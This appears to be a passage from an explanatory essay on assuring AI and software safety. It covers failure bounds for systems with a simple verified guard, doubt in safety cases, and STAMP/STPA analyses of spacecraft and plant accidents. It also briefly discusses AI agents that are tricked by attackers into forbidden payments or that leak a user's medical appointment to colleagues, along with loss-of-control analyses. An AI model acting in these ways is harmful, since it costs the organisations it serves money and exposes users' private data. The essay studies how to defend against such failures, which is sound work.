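This problem disappears if one of the systems may be perfect. A failure of the complex system suggests that this emergency is a difficult one, but whether the simple system is perfect does not depend on which emergency occurs. Littlewood and Rushby also assume the worst, that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. The chance that both fail is then at most

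C + P × Q,

where P is the chance that the complex system fails, Q is the chance that the simple one is imperfect, and C allows for causes that could defeat both, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. With C = 1 in 100,000, P = 1 in 1,000 and Q = 1 in 100, the total is 2 in 100,000.

Better proofs soon stop helping. If P and Q were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends that assessors claim a probability no lower than this for common causes. Assessors using the formula also still need to keep doubts about P and Q separate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues returned to this difficulty in a later paper, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

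Assessors who cannot separate their doubts about P and Q can use a more cautious rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that P is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that Q is too, they can be at least 85% confident that P × Q is below 1 in 100 million.

### What this would require for AI

Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot currently show that an AI model itself has few or no faults, and they call guaranteed safe AI speculative. They prefer to surround the model with guards, simpler systems that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. The model then corresponds to Sizewell's complex system, and a verified guard to the simple one.

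Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's bills proposes a forbidden payment once in 1,000 times, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the program checking its proposals is imperfect. Apart from common causes, at most 1 in 100,000 proposals then leads to a forbidden payment. One common cause would be a written rule that doesn't ban paying the same invoice twice, because the checking program would approve the second payment.

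If an attacker can trick the agent into proposing a forbidden payment every time, P is 1 and the bound rises to about 1 in 100. This bound holds for any number of attempts, because the attacker never succeeds if the guard is perfect. A filter that misses a random 1 in 1,000 attacks has a lower risk per attack than this bound, but a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 1,000 attacks. A possibly perfect guard is therefore most valuable when somebody is actively looking for failures.

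To apply the same reasoning to other AI systems, a developer would need:

- a precise rule for when the guard must step in, with evidence that it is the right rule;
- a guard simple enough for people to verify completely, including its sensors;
- a safe action for the guard to take, such as refusing a payment;
- few parts or assumptions that the guard shares with the model;
- realistic tests of how often the model fails, or the cautious assumption that it always does.

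Many systems cannot meet all of these conditions. A guard for a driverless car has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes another neural network, and nobody can plausibly call that network perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and several layers of guards for such cases. These help, but assessors must again consider that several imperfect systems may fail together. A chatbot that gives medical advice fails a different condition, because it has no precise rule for a guard to enforce.

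*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls for assurance to focus on the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI". This suits the payment agent, whose maker knows where and how people will use it. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot specify a guard for every product that other companies will build with it.

### Small doubts add up

A theorem may rest on ten assumptions, for example about the processor, the specification and the people who install the software. If each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false depends on how they are related. It is 1% if they are only ever false together, 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if they are independent, and 10% if no two are ever false together. An assessor who doesn't know how they are related should allow for 10%. Being 99% sure that all ten are true could require being 99.9% sure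 of each.

The same arithmetic shows how much a proof adds to the company's case about its weights. Suppose these are the chances that each subclaim is false:

| Subclaim | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Copies can leave only through the program | 7% | 7% |
| The program requires two accounts | 5% | 1% |
| Only an account's owner can use it | 3% | 3% |
| Every account belongs to a different current employee | 1% | 1% |
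| Total doubt, at most | 16% | 12% |

The proof raises confidence in the main claim from at least 84% to at least 88%. A more thorough search for other ways out that reduced doubt from 7% to 1% would add six points. By this method, a proof cannot remove more doubt than people had about the subclaim it supports. A proof is most useful when the other subclaims are already well supported and the main remaining doubt is about the software.

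*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to a case that an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim was that the model would not give attackers significant help with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards. To have 95% confidence in a fragment of the case with only seven parts, one would need 99.3% confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues expect that to be very hard, especially for judgements about the future, and a complete case would have many more parts.

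Their calculation assumed that every part had to be true. A case can also use separate arguments for the same claim. If two arguments each leave a 10% doubt, and the doubts are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both rely on the same test results, the doubt could remain close to 10%.

The percentages are another weakness. Barrett and colleagues used several language models as a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. The estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes. The team found confidence difficult to quantify, but thought the attempt improved the case by showing where the doubts were. They also recommend that people from outside the company search for defeaters.

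Readers can add up the doubts in a safety case only if the company has written them down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 AI companies' published plans for managing severe risks. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on stating the assumptions behind their assurance against loss of control. Only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged that such assurance needs assumptions, but it did not list them for particular measures.

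Companies also have to notice when an assumption stops being true. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends tracking the assumptions behind each conclusion, so that when a change in the system breaks an assumption, the conclusions that depend on it can be invalidated. For example, if the company installs a new cloud backup service, its evidence that copies leave only through the release program is out of date, even though the proof about the program is unchanged.

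### Where AI assurance might go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby see three main dangers for AI assurance: it may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They compare AI companies' practice with the way engineers develop aircraft controls, which they summarise in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
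2. State what the system must achieve there.
3. Look for hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Build an assurance case for the whole.

In their view, guaranteed safe AI covers only the environment, the safety requirements and verification (steps 1, 4 and 7). They consider the hardest and most error-prone work to be finding hazards, checking the requirements against them, and building the overall case (steps 3, 5 and 8). They accept that the proposal may include these steps implicitly. For instance, its world model must cover every relevant effect, which presupposes that somebody has looked for the hazards. But requiring the model to cover everything gives engineers no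 method for finding what they have missed.

Bloomfield and Rushby are harsher about other approaches. None of the corporate or national frameworks they examined mentioned safety requirements, guards or similar engineering methods. The frameworks relied instead on adjusting the model itself and on weaker checks, such as having people try to provoke bad behaviour. In their view, these checks give "very low confidence", and they know of no theory that would let assessors calculate from them how a model will behave in use.

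They also warn against concentrating only on the worst imaginable uses. A small risk can become intolerable when millions of people face it every day. A proof that a model's weights are secure does not reduce that kind of harm, so a safety case built around the proof could be sound and still address the wrong risk.

### Should the argument itself be formal?

If a computer can check a proof about software, it could also check the argument of a safety case. Engineers would translate the claims into logic, and a proof checker would check whether the main claim follows from the subclaims. It would reject the first version of the company's case, because nothing in it rules out an employee with two accounts.

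In the 2015 survey *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?*, Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher at NASA, accepted that engineers can sometimes prove that code meets a formal specification. But Graydon saw no clear evidence that formalising the safety argument around such a proof would improve the argument enough to justify the effort. Formalising it might even do harm, because fewer people could read the safety case. For example, a network engineer who knows about a forgotten connection to the company's servers may not know any formal logic. Graydon called for experiments to settle the question.

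Rushby is much more optimistic. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), he professes belief in "Leibniz' Dream", the hope that people could settle disagreements by calculation. He and Bloomfield argue that a step that is not deductive has a gap, and that assessors should know exactly where their judgement must fill it. In their method, logic connects the claims, while people still judge the evidence. They also expect language models to help translate claims into logic, although such translations can change a claim's meaning without anyone noticing.

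The two positions are closer than they seem, because an argument can be deductive without being written in symbols. Barrett and colleagues take this middle course, which they call "natural language deductivism". They write the claims in ordinary language and check that each follows from the ones below it. This is enough to find the gap with the two accounts, and the network engineer can still read the result. In a case with hundreds of steps, a computer might find gaps that tired reviewers miss, but it could not determine whether two weeks was long enough to look for another way out of the servers.

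## Are accidents caused by the faults that proofs rule out?

An assurance case can deal only with hazards that somebody has thought of. Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by asking which parts of a system might fail. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that this method misses many modern accidents, in which every part works as designed but the system as a whole is dangerous.

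*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, and the reaction produced gas. Meanwhile the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, so an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

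Engineers could have correctly proved that the automatic system always closes the outlet when the liquid level is too high, but closing the outlet helped cause the explosion.

Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are all design faults. In Leveson's view, most software-related losses come from wrong or incomplete requirements. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* cites Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Most of the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came from requirements that did not match what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings of how the software interacts with the rest of the system.

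### Safety as a matter of control

Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, proposed a model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure. Controllers enforce these constraints. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and it has:

- control actions, such as opening a valve;
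- feedback, such as a temperature reading;
- a process model, which is its picture of the system's current state (for a program, this consists of stored values);
- a way of choosing actions from that picture.

Accidents often happen because the process model is wrong. The operators at Moerdijk thought the pressure swings were normal and the reactor was warming too slowly. Their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so they added more heat.

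Controllers are themselves controlled by others, such as managers and inspectors. Shell's managers had let inexperienced operators write the instructions for restarting the reactor, and no safety expert reviewed them. Dutch inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents. An investigator who uses STAMP examines all these levels as well as the operators' mistakes.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same model to look for hazards before an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain how to apply it. It has four steps:

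1. Agree on the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls what, and with which actions and feedback.
3. For each control action, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Look for scenarios that could cause these unsafe actions.

For the third step, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four possibilities: a controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop a safe one too soon or continue it too long.

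### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA never heard from Mars Polar Lander after it turned to enter the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999. JPL, which managed the mission, investigated the loss and concluded in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* that the software had probably shut down the engines too early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could not rule out other causes, as Casani (2000) acknowledged in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

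Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software waited for two positive readings in a row from the same sensor, 10 milliseconds apart, to avoid reacting to a brief false signal. But the legs shook when they unfolded high above the ground, and tests showed that this usually produced a false signal long enough for two readings.

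The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, in *Error Checking*, reconstructed the program from the investigators' flowcharts. Simplified to one leg, it works like this:

```
every 10 milliseconds:
    previous = current
    current = read_sensor()
    if previous and current:
        touched_down = True
    if touched_down and sensor_good and enabled:
        stop_engines()

once, at a height of 40 metres:
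    if previous and current:
        sensor_good = False
    enabled = True
```

The false signal set `touched_down` to True, and nothing set it back. About a minute later, the lander reached 40 metres. The sensor had stopped giving the false signal by then, so it passed the check for faulty sensors and the program stopped the engines. The lander was already falling at about 13 metres per second. Under Martian gravity it would have hit the ground at

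√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

about nine times the planned speed. For the next lander, engineers added a line that sets `touched_down` back to False in every cycle.

To protect against false signals, the system requirements barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the ground, a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres. But the software requirements omitted this rule. Whether a proof would have caught the fault therefore depends on what engineers had tried to prove.

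| Property to prove | Would the faulty program pass? |
|---|---|
| The software requirements as written | Yes, because they require two consecutive readings from a good sensor but not that the readings be recent |
| The system requirement not to use sensor data above 40 metres | No, provided that storing a touchdown signal counts as using it |
| The engines never stop in the air, assuming that sensors signal only on the ground | Yes, because the assumption rules out the false signal |
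| The engines never stop in the air, allowing for false signals while the legs unfold | No |

The last two rows differ by a fact about the legs. Engineers had seen the false signals in a test on 16 June 1997 but did not recognise their importance. Two weeks later, the team reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A specialist in formal proofs at that meeting could easily have written the wrong assumption into the model.

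Testing also missed the fault. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but they had wired the sensors incorrectly. They corrected the wiring and did not repeat the test. Trying to prove that the software met the system requirement could have exposed the fault without that test.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes such a crash as a control loop. Vibrating legs send the computer a false signal (the feedback), so it registers that the lander is on the ground (the wrong process model) and disables the thrusters in the air (the unsafe action). Starting from the unsafe action leads an analyst to ask what could make the computer register a landing too soon.

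A team of more than 50 senior experts had considered that question before the landing. They used an older method called fault-tree analysis and listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. The contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them, but nobody had established that the program controlled this hazard.

The other four losses that Leveson studied also give a mixed picture:

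- The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because software from Ariane 4 tried to store a speed that was too large for 16 bits. A proof covering all possible speeds would have failed and exposed this, but one that assumed Ariane 4's flight path would have succeeded.
- Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low in 1999 because a program gave thruster data in English units. Its developers said the interface specification required metric units. If so, a proof against that specification would have caught the mistake.
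- A Milstar satellite ended up in a useless orbit in 1999 because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in a data file. A proof about the program alone would not have covered the file.
- Controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO for four months in 1998, after staff had changed its operating procedures and left out a command. A proof about the spacecraft's software would not have covered that change.

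Leveson's examples show that a proof helps against accidents when its specification and assumptions include the circumstances that cause them.

### A payment agent that follows its rule

Suppose engineers have proved that the program checking the bill-paying agent's proposals always enforces its rule, which allows only payments to approved vendors for amounts that match an invoice.

In an STPA of the agent, the company might list two losses, which are that it loses money or that a supplier stops delivering because it has not been paid. The corresponding hazards are paying money the company does not owe and failing to pay money it does owe. In the control structure, managers oversee the employees who maintain the vendor list and enter invoices. The agent uses these records to propose payments, the program checks the proposed payments, and the bank carries them out. Bank statements and suppliers'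 complaints provide feedback.

All the unsafe actions in this table comply with the rule:

| Unsafe action | Why the rule allows it | Organisational control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays a genuine invoice | The rule limits payments but doesn't require any | A named employee reviews unpaid invoices a week before they are due |
| It pays for goods that never arrived | The vendor is approved and the amount matches | Warehouse staff, who cannot enter invoices, confirm each delivery |
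| It sends a vendor's money to a fraudster's account | The rule covers the vendor's identity but not the account number | Staff phone the vendor on a number already on file before changing its account |
| It pays for one delivery twice, because the vendor sent two invoices | Each amount matches an invoice | Staff compare invoices with the original order |
| It pays before the company has settled a complaint about quality | The rule has no condition about timing | The purchasing manager can put an invoice on hold |
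| It keeps paying monthly invoices after a contract has ended | The vendor is still on the list | The contract's manager must tell the finance department when it ends |

In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. The fraudster might email a clerk, posing as the vendor, and ask the company to use a new bank account. Once the clerk updates the file, the agent's process model is wrong. The real vendor may not complain for weeks, and every payment in the meantime passes the check.

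The company can turn some of the controls into stricter rules. The checking program could block any payment that lacks a delivery record, and engineers could prove that it does. But the warehouse worker might sign for boxes without opening them, and no proof about the program would reveal that.

Leveson therefore extends the control loop to management, where managers need responsibility, authority and accountability. The purchasing manager responsible for disputed invoices needs the authority to stop a payment, and somebody has to check whether the manager uses it. If the company judges the finance staff only by how quickly they pay invoices, the staff will have a reason to discourage payment holds.

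### Safety engineering for AI systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with formal specification. Its example is an AI agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason to colleagues. The calendar and email tools both work properly, and the harm comes from using them together.

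The researchers first asked what each affected person values, and treated the opposite as a loss. One loss for the user is a leak of private information, and one for the other people at the meeting is not hearing about the change in time. From these losses, the researchers derived two precise specifications. An email must not contain data that is private from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee directly after changing an event.

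They propose that software outside the agent intercept each action and apply a policy that blocks it, requires it, allows it without asking, or asks the user. They would ask the user only in uncertain or high-stakes cases, because people who get too many confirmation requests stop reading them carefully.

Doshi and colleagues described this design in Alloy, a tool that searches all sequences of events up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks when the model lacked the policies. It found none once they were added, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify everyone. The researchers checked only a small model and had not yet built the software to enforce the policies in a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because leaking the medical appointment complies with the specification if the calendar labels it "public".

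Other research applies STPA to more serious AI risks. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried it on an outline safety case for controlling an advanced AI system and found that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to help safety staff analyse how people could lose control of AI. The latter paper did not compare STPA with other methods, and it acknowledges that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find everything.

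AI can also help with the analysis, but this creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. When its developers applied STPA to the tool, they found that somebody could steer the results by tampering with the system description, and that the tool might email a report before anyone had resolved its errors. They derived a new safety constraint for the tool from each hazard.

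The best evidence for STPA is a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant, described by Leveson. One expert team used STPA and another used HAZOP, the usual method in the chemical industry, to analyse the same equipment. Neither team knew that the equipment had later caught fire. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when part of the plant shut down. The STPA team found this problem with less than half the people and less than half the time. The result is impressive, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson says there have been very few scientific comparisons.

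### The reply from formal methods

Researchers in formal methods can accept most of this and point out that a hazard analysis only produces a list of constraints, and somebody must still make the system obey them. Mars Polar Lander is an example. Its engineers had written the constraint that would have saved it into the system requirements, but the software requirements omitted it. If they had tried to prove that the software requirements guaranteed everything in the system requirements, the proof would have failed because of that omission.

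The two methods therefore complement each other. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* uses STPA to derive requirements for control software, and engineers could then prove that a program meets them. Doshi and colleagues also worked in this order.

A second reply is that none of the five spacecraft losses involved an attacker. An attacker can trigger even a very rare bug on purpose, and a proof of memory safety rules out a whole class of such bugs, including ones nobody has found. An STPA of the payment agent might include the scenario "an attacker takes over the checking program", but it would not locate the faulty line of code.

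Leveson considers STPA suitable for analysing deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), she argued that organisational and social factors contribute to major security losses at least as much as technical ones. The fraudulent email to the clerk, for example, works without any software bug. An AI company needs protection against such attacks as well as those that exploit software bugs.

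The accident record can also mislead people about where to spend their effort. Suppose a new system has 90 coding faults and 10 requirements faults. Testing removes 99% of the coding faults but only 20% of the requirements faults, leaving about 1 coding fault and 8 requirements faults. Accident investigators would then mostly find bad requirements. This would justify more work on requirements, but not neglecting the code, because coding faults stay rare only as long as people keep looking for them.

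### What they still disagree about

One disagreement is about whether to estimate probabilities. Rushby and Littlewood try to estimate the chance that verified software is imperfect. In Leveson's STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) summarises her position as "probability is unknowable". Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience making such estimates, which supports Leveson's view. But a regulator who gives up on probabilities has no clear way to decide when the remaining risk is small enough.

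They also disagree about backups. Leveson argues that redundancy adds complexity and does little against design faults. Ariane 5's main and backup computers both shut down because they received the same unexpected value. Littlewood and Rushby's pair of systems is less vulnerable to such a shared failure because the second system is simple and works differently.

Leveson considers it infeasible to assure complex software after engineers have finished it. That now looks too pessimistic for narrow properties, since Claude's no-crash proofs were about existing libraries. Her view is still reasonable for requirements, because a company that discovers a dangerous requirement late may have to redesign the whole product.

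### Do certificates breed complacency?

Leveson found complacency in all five spacecraft losses and considers it the root of most of the other problems. The office in charge of the Titan rocket that launched the Milstar satellite had halved its support for monitoring software development because it considered the software mature and stable. Mars Polar Lander's engineers gained some confidence from a test in which the software correctly handled a sensor stuck in the "on" position, but they had not tested a brief false signal.

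The 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan is closer to the worry about certificates. Leveson reports that investigators concluded assurance work had focused on showing the aircraft was safe instead of looking for unsafe features. Leveson thinks this is typical when assurance comes late, because everyone is under pressure not to find a serious problem.

These cases show that people can rely too much on past success, a passed test or a safety document. They are weaker evidence about formal proofs, because none of the misplaced confidence came from a proof. Investigators also knew that each project had ended badly, and they don't investigate the many confident teams that presumably had no accident. A proof might make people more careful if it comes with a clear list of assumptions, as seL4's does.

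The worry also applies to STAMP, Leveson's own method. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that the more detailed a STAMP analysis is, the more likely people are to mistake passing it for being safe.

Researchers could test whether a proof makes inspectors search less thoroughly, although nobody seems to have done so. They could plant faults in the records and procedures around a payment agent and ask three groups of inspectors to find them. One group would receive a valid proof about the checking program, another a completed STPA, and the third neither. If the inspectors with the proof found fewer faults or stopped looking sooner, regulators would have good reason to withhold proofs until inspectors had finished their own search.
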